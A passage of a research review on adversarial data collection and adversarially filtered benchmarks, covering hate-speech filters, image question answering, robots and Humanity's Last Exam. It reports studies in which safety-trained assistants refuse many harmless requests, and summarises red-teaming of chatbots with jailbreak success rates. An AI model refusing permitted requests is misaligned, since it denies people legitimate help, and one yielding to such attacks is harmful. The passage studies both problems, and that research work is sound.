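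The translation test measured one specific skill, while the multiple-choice tests covered the same range as the full datasets. This may be why concentrating on hard cases helped in one study and not in the other. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used answers from thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of each example in six datasets, and found that neither easy nor hard training data improved results consistently across the full range of difficulty. The training method also matters, since Pikus and colleagues found large gains from the hardest problems in reinforcement learning.

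### What people can add

All these substitutes are limited by their starting material. AFLite only selects from existing examples, so it can't create unusual ones. BART learned adversarial strategies from human adversaries, and its complex questions often didn't match the intended answer. GPT-3 received equal numbers of examples with each label but rarely wrote a contradiction, probably because it had learned from mostly coherent text. Liu and colleagues found that it copied simple transformations more reliably than abstract patterns of reasoning.

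Automatic checking adds another limit. Kazoom and colleagues keep an example only if three language models agree on its label, which throws out valid examples that any of the three gets wrong. This matters little for improving a small RoBERTa model, since the checkers are far stronger, but it is a serious drawback for improving a model as capable as the checkers, because the most useful examples would be among those rejected. A person can write a question that no current model can answer and explain why the answer is right.

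BART and the GPT-3 model behind WANLI are both several generations old, and current language models may be much better at inventing new kinds of example. Researchers could test this by giving people and a current model the same passages, adversary and budget, and having people check all the labels. They could then compare how well models trained on each dataset answer ordinary questions from other domains.

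## Does the answer hold for hate-speech detection, assistant safety, images and robots?

As in question answering and inference, studies of other tasks mostly find that training on adversarial examples raises scores on adversarial tests, while scores on ordinary examples stay about the same or fall. How much this matters depends on who uses the model. Few people try to make a question-answering system fail, but people who post abuse often look for wording that a filter will miss. An adversarial test therefore resembles part of what a filter faces in use, and a gain there can justify some loss on ordinary messages. Much of that loss comes from blocking harmless messages, and assistants that learn to refuse harmful requests can similarly refuse harmless ones.

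### Offensive messages

Unlike Adversarial NLI, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) had a control group that wrote examples without a model to fool. In the adversarial group, crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that a BERT classifier marked as safe. The classifier had been trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The team collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. In rounds 2 and 3, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. The control group wrote 3,000 offensive messages under otherwise identical instructions.

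Writers got 74.3% of their messages past the classifiers in round 1, 31.1% in round 2 and 18.3% in round 3. The original classifier also judged every message, and it missed about 74%, 76% and 83% of them in the three rounds. Since the writers could still fool an unchanged model, their success rate fell because the classifiers improved, not because the writers were tired or less skilled.

The table compares classifiers' F1 scores for the offensive class after training on the new messages. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

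| New training messages | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scores zero on the adversarial messages by design, so the fair comparison is between 41.8 and 67.6. The gap was much wider in round 3, where the scores were 13.7 and 59.9. By then, only 1.2% of the writers' messages contained profanity, compared with 18.2% in the control group, and the writers relied more on negation and figures of speech.

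The adversarially trained classifier caught slightly more of the offensive Wikipedia comments than the ordinarily trained one (86% against 82%), but a much smaller share of the comments it flagged were offensive (71% against 82%). A likely reason is that the adversarial writers contributed only offensive messages, while the harmless examples came from friendly small talk. Its training data therefore had many polite-sounding insults but few harmless messages that resembled them.

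The improvement also depended on the kind of message. When Dinan and colleagues asked workers to continue a conversation instead of writing a single message, the workers' average score against the best classifier rose from 1.6 to 2.89 out of 5. One worker answered a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count". That reply is not offensive on its own, and training on three rounds of single messages had not prepared the classifier for it.

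### Hate speech, with errors in both directions

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked 20 trained annotators to write hateful entries that a model would miss and harmless entries that it would flag. In round 1, the model was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from eleven existing datasets. Over four rounds, the annotators wrote 41,255 entries, of which 54% were hateful. The share of entries that the model got wrong fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three rounds.

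From round 2 on, half the entries were existing entries edited slightly to reverse their label, for instance by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers, so this half of the data is not strictly adversarial.

The main independent test was HateCheck, for which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote cases covering 29 abilities that a hate-speech detector should have. They chose them based on earlier research and interviews with civil-society groups. The original model got 60% of the cases right, and the model also trained on the first three rounds got 95%.

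The improvement was uneven. Round 1 entries were 65% hateful. After training on them, the model recognized 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases but only 67% of its harmless ones, a lower share than before. Later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, many of them in closely matched pairs, and accuracy on harmless cases rose to 93%.

HateCheck was not fully independent of the training data. In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of known weaknesses of hate-speech models, and HateCheck tests similar ones. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, 21 entries in the dataset are identical to HateCheck cases. The study also had no comparison group of annotators who wrote entries without a model to fool, so the gain could come as much from well-trained, expert annotators and careful editing as from trying to fool a model.

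The German study by Goldzycher and colleagues shows the opposite imbalance. In the round that used flagged newspaper sentences, over 98% of the examples were harmless. Adding 800 examples from that round to the training data reduced the classifier's score on direct threats from 93.6% to 66.5%, while adding 800 from a mixture of all four rounds reduced it only to 86.5%. If a team collects mostly one kind of error, the model can overcorrect and start making the other kind.

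### What a HateCheck score leaves out

HateCheck consists of difficult cases, while a filter on a real platform mostly sees harmless posts. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had people label 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from a single day and found that about 0.7% were hateful. They tested publicly available detectors, which were not chosen for adversarial training. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the day's tweets.

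Average precision measures how many of the posts a detector ranks as most hateful are hateful, and it depends heavily on how common hate is. A detector that ranked posts at random would score about 69% on the English version of HateCheck, where 69% of cases are hateful, but less than 1% on the tweets. The fall from 87.2% to 9.4% is therefore partly due to hate being rarer in the tweets, but the lower score still reflects what moderators would face.

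False alarms matter so much because few posts are hateful. As a rough illustration, suppose a filter did as well on everyday posts as Vidgen's best model did on HateCheck, catching 95% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging 7% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 posts, 700 would be hateful and the filter would catch 665. It would also flag 6,951 harmless posts, so only about 9% of flagged posts would be hateful. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, because HateCheck's harmless cases are designed to resemble hate. Adversarial training that helps a filter catch a few more hateful posts could still make it less useful if it also raises the false-alarm rate by a percentage point or two.

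### Questions about images

Visual question answering models answer questions about pictures. They could help blind and partially sighted people, who have no reason to fool the model, so accuracy on ordinary questions matters most for this use. Training on adversarial questions barely changed that accuracy.

*Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) collected 243,000 questions about 37,900 images over three rounds. For each question, the writer tried to fool one of three models, chosen at random. The table shows results for one of those models, UNITER, on the adversarial test and on VQA v2, the usual test of visual question answering.

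| Training questions | Adversarial test | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8 | 72.7 |
| Adversarial only | about 25 | 60.0 |
| Both | 24.1 | 72.7 |

As in question answering about text, training on adversarial questions alone lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, and mixing the two kinds removed the loss. Li and colleagues also compared ordinary and mixed training on six other models, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than a point each time. Mixed training also improved UNITER's accuracy on four outside tests of reworded questions, logic and reasoning, but only by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Li and colleagues didn't test the effect of adding an equal number of new ordinary questions instead, so even these small gains may come from having more data.

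The gain on the adversarial test was also small, given that people score about 78% on it. The models did not become steadily harder to fool, either. The confirmed fooling rate was 35.2% in round 1, 49.0% in round 2 and 34.4% in round 3, when the team added images from new sources. The share of counting questions in a sample rose each round, from 23% to 35%, so the writers had evidently found a weakness that retraining did not fix.

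In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested a range of models on 28,522 questions that had fooled a single strong model. The best score, 33.5%, came from a model built to read text in images, although several others beat it on ordinary questions. Further training on some of the adversarial questions raised a different model's score only from 28.7% to 33.1%. Some of the questions required abilities that the models didn't have. About 12% had answers outside the fixed list from which the models chose, and others required reading text in the image, which more examples can't teach a model that has no means of recognizing letters.

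Some of the questions' difficulty was specific to one training run, as in *Beat the AI*. The model used during collection scored 10.3% on the final questions, while a freshly trained copy scored 26.6%.

The ordinary questions in this comparison were also partly adversarial. Writers for the original VQA dataset had to ask something that a "smart robot" probably couldn't answer, but they had no model to test their questions on. Models came close to human accuracy on those questions and did far worse on the ones people wrote while testing a real model, so trying questions on a model is evidently a better way to find hard ones than guessing.

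### Assistants and harmful requests

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) extended the approach from classifiers to chatbots. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into offensive replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The researchers then used the conversations to make the system safer. Much current research on assistants replaces the crowdworkers with programs that search for requests that lead a model to give a harmful answer.

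Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarial training leaves models fragile because it uses too narrow a range of requests. Earlier methods search hard for the worst small change to each request, but only for a small, fixed set of requests. A model trained this way may withstand an elaborate attack that resembles its training examples, then comply when someone simply rewords the request.

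Hu and colleagues widened the set by having a second language model write 1,000 different requests for each type of harmful behaviour and keeping the 16 that worked best against the model they were training. They prove that replacing natural requests with generated ones changes the average worst-case loss by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generated requests differ from natural ones. The guarantee is weaker when the generator's requests are less like natural ones, and ε is hard to measure for requests that people might make in future.

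The table shows results for Llama 3 8B under five attack methods, tested on 100 types of harmful behaviour. The last column gives the model's score on XSTest, which uses harmless requests that sound risky to check whether a model refuses too much.

| Training | Any attack succeeded | Attack using generated requests | Most successful other attack | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 100% | 98% | 99% | 66.0% |
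| Fixed set of examples | 88% | 88% | 13% | 46.4% |
| Broader set of examples | 36% | 32% | 8% | 46.4% |

Broader coverage reduced the overall failure rate from 88% to 36%, but nearly all of the improvement came on one attack, whose requests are generated in the same way as the new training data. The older method already did well on the other four attacks. The test used different harmful behaviours from the training data, so the model had not simply memorized the requests. Still, the result resembles Adversarial NLI, where training helped most on tests collected with the same adversary. Attacks from a different kind of generator would better test whether the training covers natural requests more widely.

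Other results in the paper support the case for variety. Increasing the number of different requests per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the generated attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The effectiveness of the requests also mattered. At equal levels of compliance with harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective ones blocked 78% of these attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Keeping only successful attacks therefore helped here, whereas it tended to hurt in question answering. One explanation is that a question-answering model has to do well on easy questions too, while a safety test counts only the requests that get through.

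### Refusing harmless requests

Both kinds of adversarial training made Llama 3 comply with far fewer harmless requests on XSTest. General benchmarks would not have shown this drop, since the model's score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed (63.8% before and 63.9% after the broader training). For Qwen 2.5 14B, compliance fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with the fixed set and to 46.4% with the broader one. Hu and colleagues could recover some compliance by weakening the training, and when compliance was close to the original model's, their method was still about as robust as earlier ones.

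Refusals of this kind also result from safety training that isn't adversarial. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals raised the rate of successful defence above 90% for two models, but the models then refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The paper explains that training a model to give a particular reply to one request also makes that reply more likely for another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two requests internally. If it processes a harmless medical question much like a harmful one, training it to refuse the harmful question will also make it more likely to refuse the harmless one.

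Harmless examples can limit the spread if they are close enough to the harmful ones. The two can share wording, since words like "drop" and "execute" are routine in database commands. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training requests, extracted the harmless phrases that had come to trigger refusals, and used them to build 248 harmless examples. These reduced unnecessary refusals more than about 22,000 general-purpose examples did. The close pairs in Vidgen's hate-speech data work the same way, and so would harmless requests that people write to find where an assistant wrongly refuses.

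The wording of the training replies matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split them into a refusal and an explanation of the reason. Training only on the explanations reduced false refusals and rarely made the models less safe. A model can easily learn a standard refusal as a reflex, much as it learns an annotation artifact. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that a model can look perfectly safe because it always begins with a refusal, yet be unable to correct itself once an unsafe answer has begun.

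Safety training can cause unnecessary refusals, but the evidence doesn't show whether human adversarial data causes more of them than ordinary safety data. No study seems to have given two groups the same pay and instructions, asked one to fool an assistant and the other to write harmful requests without one, and compared the resulting models on both safety and unnecessary refusals.

### Robots and a different method with the same name

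In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) use "adversarial" in a different sense. One person operates a robot remotely to demonstrate a task while another interferes by moving the object just before the robot grasps it, shifting the container or changing the instruction halfway through. No model takes part in the collection, so nobody looks for a model's errors or selects demonstrations because a model would fail on them. The method is closer to ordinary collection with deliberate disturbances.

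The team fine-tuned an existing robot model to pick up fruit and place it on a plate. The full ordinary and disturbed datasets were about the same size (90,000 and 96,000 video frames) and took about the same time to collect, but collecting the disturbed one required two people. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Demonstrations | Picking, still scene | Placing, still scene | Picking, disturbed scene | Placing, disturbed scene | Average |
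|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 50% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 20% of the disturbed | 50% | 75% | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| All disturbed | 90% | 88% | 83% | 94% | 89% |

Robots trained on a fifth of the demonstrations in which a person disturbed the scene did much better than robots trained on all the ordinary demonstrations, but most of the difference came from tests in which a person also disturbed the scene. In still scenes, they were no better at picking up fruit.

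The ordinary set was also unusually narrow. Its demonstrations kept the fruit near the middle of the table and the table at one height, while the disturbed ones varied both. At the usual height, the model trained on the ordinary set succeeded in 80 to 100% of attempts when the fruit was near the middle and in none when it was elsewhere. Ordinary demonstrations with varied starting positions might have fixed much of this without a second person. Huang and colleagues did not test that, and they ran only ten trials per task on one family of tasks.

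The disturbances may still have taught the model something that varied starting positions would not have. They made the operator miss and try again, and the resulting model also tried again after closing its gripper on nothing. Robots in homes and factories will encounter people who move things without meaning to make them fail. The demonstrations therefore resemble actual use, but for a different reason than the abusive messages do.

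### How varied the adversaries are

Real adversaries won't limit themselves to the tricks in the training data, so a model needs to train against a wide range of attacks. Training against one kind often gives little protection against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested this on models that score text, including search rankers and reward models. Training against small word changes made the models more robust to such changes, but did not reliably help against inserted content and sometimes made them more vulnerable to it. Adversarial training did not have to reduce ordinary performance. The attacks in the study were generated by programs, and may be less varied than attacks written by people.

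Some annotators in round 2 of the hate-speech study also repeated themselves. They found a sentence pattern that worked and reused it with different group names until Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates. The study's results also suggest that the first round's data, which annotators wrote without guidance, was too narrow. Training on it raised the model's F1 on that round's test from 44.8 to 90.2 but lowered its score on round 3 from 66.1 to 62.9. Adding the data from round 2, when annotators worked through a list of strategies and made matched edits, raised the round 3 score to 77.0.

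A model can look more robust than it is when the same small team writes both its training and test data. When Vidgen and colleagues tested a model on entries from annotators who had written none of its training data, its performance dropped substantially. So they took about half of each test set from such annotators. That is a sensible minimum for any system with real adversaries, since almost none of the people trying to get past it will have contributed to its training data.

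## Do tests built to defeat one model measure others fairly?

A test made from one model's mistakes is usually harder for other models too, but it can rank them wrongly. It puts the model used to select the questions at a disadvantage, along with models that make similar mistakes. Selection also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, and the question is then selected as one of its mistakes.

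### How selection can reverse a ranking

Suppose a team has 1,000 questions and keeps only the 200 that an adversary model misses. Model B answers 70% of the original 1,000 correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the adversary's. Model C answers 85% correctly, but 140 of its 150 errors are on the 200 questions the team kept.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 | Errors among the 200 kept | Score on the 200 kept |
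|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B | 70% | 60 | 70% |
| C | 85% | 140 | 30% |

C is the best of the three models on the full set, yet B beats it by 40 points on the selected questions. The score on those questions is

score = 1 − P(model is wrong | adversary is wrong)

A model's score on an adversarially collected test depends on how many errors it makes and on how far those errors overlap with those of the model the test was built to defeat. Developers could therefore raise the score by building a model that makes different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer.

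The example exaggerates the problem. Some questions are hard for every model, so a real model B would probably miss more than 60 of the 200. Researchers have to measure how much selection distorts rankings in practice.

### Eighteen adversaries and four tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined whether tests filtered against one model measure others fairly. They adapted AFLite, which removes examples that simple classifiers can easily predict, so that it could filter a test set without training on it. They filtered four tests with each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the adversary. The tests were SNLI, MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then fine-tuned the same 18 models separately and scored every model on every filtered test.

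Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none exceeded 45% (chance is 33%) after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa.

The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on three of the four tests as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on crude cues, so filtering with a weak adversary leaves many examples that contradict those cues. A strong adversary answers these examples correctly and so removes them. If so, the weak models did worst on tests selected by models with the same weaknesses.

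The ranking of the 18 models also changed depending on the adversary. Strong adversaries distorted it severely on the two NLI tests. On the commonsense tests, better models still tended to score higher, but their exact order varied.

Some of this instability is due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the NLI tests filtered with strong adversaries, the 18 models' scores spanned about ten points, so adjacent models in the ranking were only about 0.6 points apart on average. A larger test would make the ranking more stable.

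Almost every model fell in the ranking on a test filtered with its own pretrained model, typically by several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Chance does not explain these drops, so a larger test would not remove them. The adversary and the model being scored were fine-tuned in separate runs, so the errors they shared probably came from pretraining or from the model's design.

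The evidence is thinner for tests that people write. Phang and colleagues tested models on Adversarial NLI after training them only on SNLI and MultiNLI. Most scored at chance on rounds 2 and 3, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa, the adversary in those rounds, scored well below chance. In *Beat the AI*, too, whether BERT or RoBERTa scored higher depended on which of them the question writers had tried to fool.

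Even so, stronger models generally kept their advantage on both human-written datasets. People may be better than a filter at finding weaknesses that many models share. But the models those datasets were written to defeat were weaker than the ones that distorted rankings most in the filtering experiment, and Phang and colleagues could study only two such datasets. A human-written test designed to defeat a very strong model might be less fair.

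### Should a test leave out what models already do well?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial selection even when it doesn't change how models rank. They argue that a test of reading should cover every skill that reading requires. If the adversary handles negation reliably, few questions about negation will survive selection. A new model that handles negation badly could then score well, and nobody would notice the weakness.

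In Kaushik and colleagues' randomized study, training on adversarial data improved performance on adversarial tests but reduced it on ordinary questions. A team that used only adversarial tests would have missed the losses.

Bowman and Dahl also worry about incentives, because a model can top a leaderboard by making fewer errors than the adversary or by making different ones, as model B does in the example above. They suggest that researchers could exploit this by pretraining a model only on text that the adversary had never seen. This would make the two models' mistakes less likely to coincide without making the new model better.

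Kiela and colleagues offer the best-known defence of adversarial tests, arguing that systems in critical roles have to cope with the worst case. They accept that test writers may concentrate on one weakness while models get worse at something else unnoticed. To address this, they propose scoring models on every earlier round and on good fixed tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They compare this to software testing, where discarding old tests after writing new ones would be a bad idea.

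To make tests depend less on one model, they recommend having writers try to fool several models with different designs. Dynabench's fourth round of NLI collection used two models. They concede that this can't guarantee fairness to future models. The approach assumes that current models, taken together, are good enough for their errors to show which cases are difficult.

Keeping questions from earlier rounds helps measure skills that a later adversary has mastered. It doesn't help with skills that the first adversary already had, because questions about those were scarce from the beginning. To measure those skills, a team needs the ordinary tests that Kiela and colleagues also recommend.

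Both sides agree that many ordinary tests have become too easy. Bowman and Dahl point out that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as much test data to detect. They estimate that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. The best practical argument for selecting hard examples is that far fewer questions are needed to find differences between strong models.

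Bowman and Dahl reject adversarial selection for fixed tests, but they suggest live contests that compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each system. Kiela and colleagues similarly treat the rate at which people fool a model as a measure of its quality. In such a contest, people look for each model's own weaknesses, so no model has to answer questions chosen because another model got them wrong.

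The results of such a contest depend on the writers' skill, so organizers would need to assign writers to models at random. A low fooling rate shows that a model's failures are hard to find, but they may still be common in ordinary use.

### Why wrong answers accumulate

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions, or 5%, have wrong reference answers, and that the adversary is marked wrong on all 50. If it answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, it misses 95 of them. A team that keeps everything marked wrong ends up with 145 questions, of which about 34% have wrong reference answers. A better adversary makes this worse:

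| Adversary's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share that are faulty | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% | 66% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% | 28% |

In general, if a share e of the original reference answers is wrong and the adversary's accuracy on the rest is a, the faulty share of the new test is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

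As a approaches 1, the faulty share approaches 100%. A perfect model would have scored 95% on the original test. It would score 28% on the test selected with the stronger adversary, and researchers could easily mistake that low score for a lack of ability.

Real tests should contain somewhat fewer faulty questions than this. An adversary sometimes makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference answer, especially on multiple-choice questions, and the team then discards the question. Human checkers also remove faulty questions. If they catch nine out of ten without rejecting any sound ones, five faulty questions remain. They make up 5% of the test with the weaker adversary but 21% with the stronger one, so checking that was adequate for an older model may be inadequate for its successor.

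Keeping only questions that several models get wrong may make a test fairer between model families, but the answers then need more careful checking. Suppose a second model must also fail, and it misses half of the 95 sound questions that the first one missed. About 48 sound questions remain, along with all 50 faulty ones, so just over half of the test is now faulty.

Phang and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. Five people had labelled each example in the original NLI tests. Their average agreement was 88.5% across all of MultiNLI, but 73.2% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. For SNLI, it fell from 88.1% to the same 73.2%. Agreement on the examples that the filter removed in its first pass was close to 90% whichever model was the adversary.

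Low agreement can mean that a label is wrong, but people may also have good reasons to disagree. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, though some regulators have argued otherwise. On such examples, a model can outscore individual people by learning which answer most people give. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these examples and having models predict the distribution of people's answers, since marking one answer as right hides the disagreement.

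Careful checking can prevent much of this. After Nie and colleagues removed disputed examples from Adversarial NLI, people agreed on the remaining labels about as often as they do for SNLI.

### The case of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best-known current test of this kind, because leading models were scoring above 90% on older academic tests. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to it. It has 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, and the organizers keep a further set private. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

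Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if the models couldn't solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed. Specialists with graduate degrees then reviewed and helped improve these questions, and organizers and trained reviewers made the final selection. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and could become co-authors of the paper.

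The first eight models that Phan and colleagues report scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. They acknowledge that the scores are low partly by design, because the screening tried to remove any question that existing models could answer. Models scored above zero partly because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. New copies of the adversaries in *Beat the AI* likewise answered some questions that the originals had gotten wrong. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

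Later models did much better. GPT-5 reached 25.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%, according to the version published in *Nature* (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026). Comparing these scores with those of the first models can exaggerate the improvement, because using a model to screen the questions could only lower that model's score.

Faulty questions were also more likely to pass the screening. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers, and the models failed on all of them, those 3,500 would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that passed. The 5% is only an assumption, and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but the calculation shows how many faulty questions the screening could leave for reviewers to catch. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers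 spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

The rule for multiple-choice questions seems especially risky. Models that do worse than random guessing tend to choose particular options that are marked wrong. The question might contain a clever trap, but the same pattern appears when the models are right and the reference answer is wrong.

#### How many of the answers are wrong?

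FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder reports that it concluded about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of published research. But the exam's organizers put disagreement among experts at 18% for a health-focused group of questions, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question.

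*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation. The researchers also ran several leading models on each question eight times to find where the models' answers conflicted strongly with the reference answer. Where a question seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections and a third group made the final decision.

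The reviewers judged 668 questions sound as written, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Almost three-quarters of the exam was therefore repaired or left uncertain, but not all of those questions were wrong. Many repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and the uncertain questions may be correct.

One repaired question concerns a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The reference answer was "less than 1", because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can make the two copies disagree. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The original answer may well be correct on real hardware, so the question could equally be called ambiguous.

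They then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, and listed detailed scores for seven. In the table, "revised questions" are those where the question or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
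| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

These figures give an estimate of how many errors affected scores. Gemini gained 29.9 points on the revised questions and 7.8 points overall. If the overall gain came entirely from the revised questions, they make up about 26% of the test (7.8/29.9). The same calculation gives almost exactly this figure for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

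The errors lowered every model's score but left the overall ranking unchanged, apart from a tie that the corrections broke. Correcting them shrank Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The original exam therefore ranked these models reasonably well overall, but its scores were a poor measure of their knowledge.

All seven models in this comparison came out after the exam was finished, so none helped select the questions. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the screening was unfair to the models used for it. Some of the seven may still be at a disadvantage because they resemble those earlier models.

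The corrected scores could be slightly too high because Zhai and colleagues found faulty questions partly by looking for disagreement between models and the reference answers. This method is good at finding errors that lowered models' scores, but would tend to miss wrong reference answers that the models also gave. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, though Qwen3-Max's score rose about as much as the other models' scores.

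The exam's faulty answers also made models look more overconfident than they were. Phan and colleagues had found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and took this to mean that the models failed to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Zhai and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions and from 45 to 36 over the whole text-only exam. Some of the confident answers marked wrong were evidently correct, but most of the miscalibration on the whole exam remained.

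The scores in the table date from early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models. As scores rise, errors in the original exam matter more. A model that scored close to 100% would have to reproduce many wrong answers, which would suggest that it had memorized them.

### Ways to make such tests fairer

Test builders can select questions using models they don't intend to rank. For FACTS, a group of factuality tests, Google DeepMind screens questions with open-weight models that it excludes from the evaluation. This prevents the most direct penalty, which is testing a model on questions chosen because it got them wrong. It doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a developer's open and closed models may share training data and so make similar errors.

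Test makers can look for this bias by comparing models from the families used to screen questions with models from other families. JMedEthicBench, a Japanese test of medical safety, allows this comparison, but its filter kept questions that the screening models had refused to answer. Refusing is often the safe response on this test, so any bias could favour the screening families instead of penalizing them. Because the direction of the bias depends on what the filter keeps, teams should work out that direction before interpreting a difference between families.

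Some evidence suggests that selection doesn't always change how models rank. In a 2025 benchmark of bias in language models, the ranking remained stable when the researchers changed the threshold for selecting questions. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the threshold, but it doesn't show that a different adversary would have produced the same ranking. Phang and colleagues ran a harder test by changing the adversary itself.

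Sung and colleagues' measure, AdvScore, checks whether a question is harder for models than for people of comparable ability, so a question that nobody can answer, perhaps because its reference answer is wrong, gets no credit for defeating a model. The measure can also show when a test has gone out of date, as with the two older collections on which models had overtaken people. It would be expensive to use for an exam at the edge of expert knowledge, because few people could serve as the comparison for each subject.

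Adversarial selection can also affect how a team marks answers. For *EuroExec* (2026), a test of judgment on European business decisions, authors revised each item until a language model's answer no longer satisfied a checklist of required facts, which took about 30 attempts on average. They could change the question, the checklist or both. Changing the question can make it more demanding, but adding a fact to the checklist that another expert might not consider essential can make a good answer fail. To measure how often this happened, experts who didn't write the items could answer them and have their answers marked with the same checklists.

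Test builders can fix the ranking problem in filtered tests by keeping a random sample of the questions that the adversary answered correctly and giving them extra weight. In the first example, a team could keep all 200 questions that the adversary missed, add a random 200 of the other 800, and count each added question four times. Model B would get 140 of the first group right and about 140 of the second, for a weighted total of 140 + 4 × 140 = 700 out of 1,000. Model C would get 60 of the first group right and, on average, 197.5 of the second, for a total of 60 + 4 × 197.5 = 850. On average, the scores match the 70% and 85% from the full set, with 400 questions instead of 1,000.

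This works only if the team starts with a collection that represents the task. When people write every question to defeat a live model, no such collection exists, so the team would need to collect ordinary questions separately and report the two scores side by side. Phang and colleagues also advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's score.
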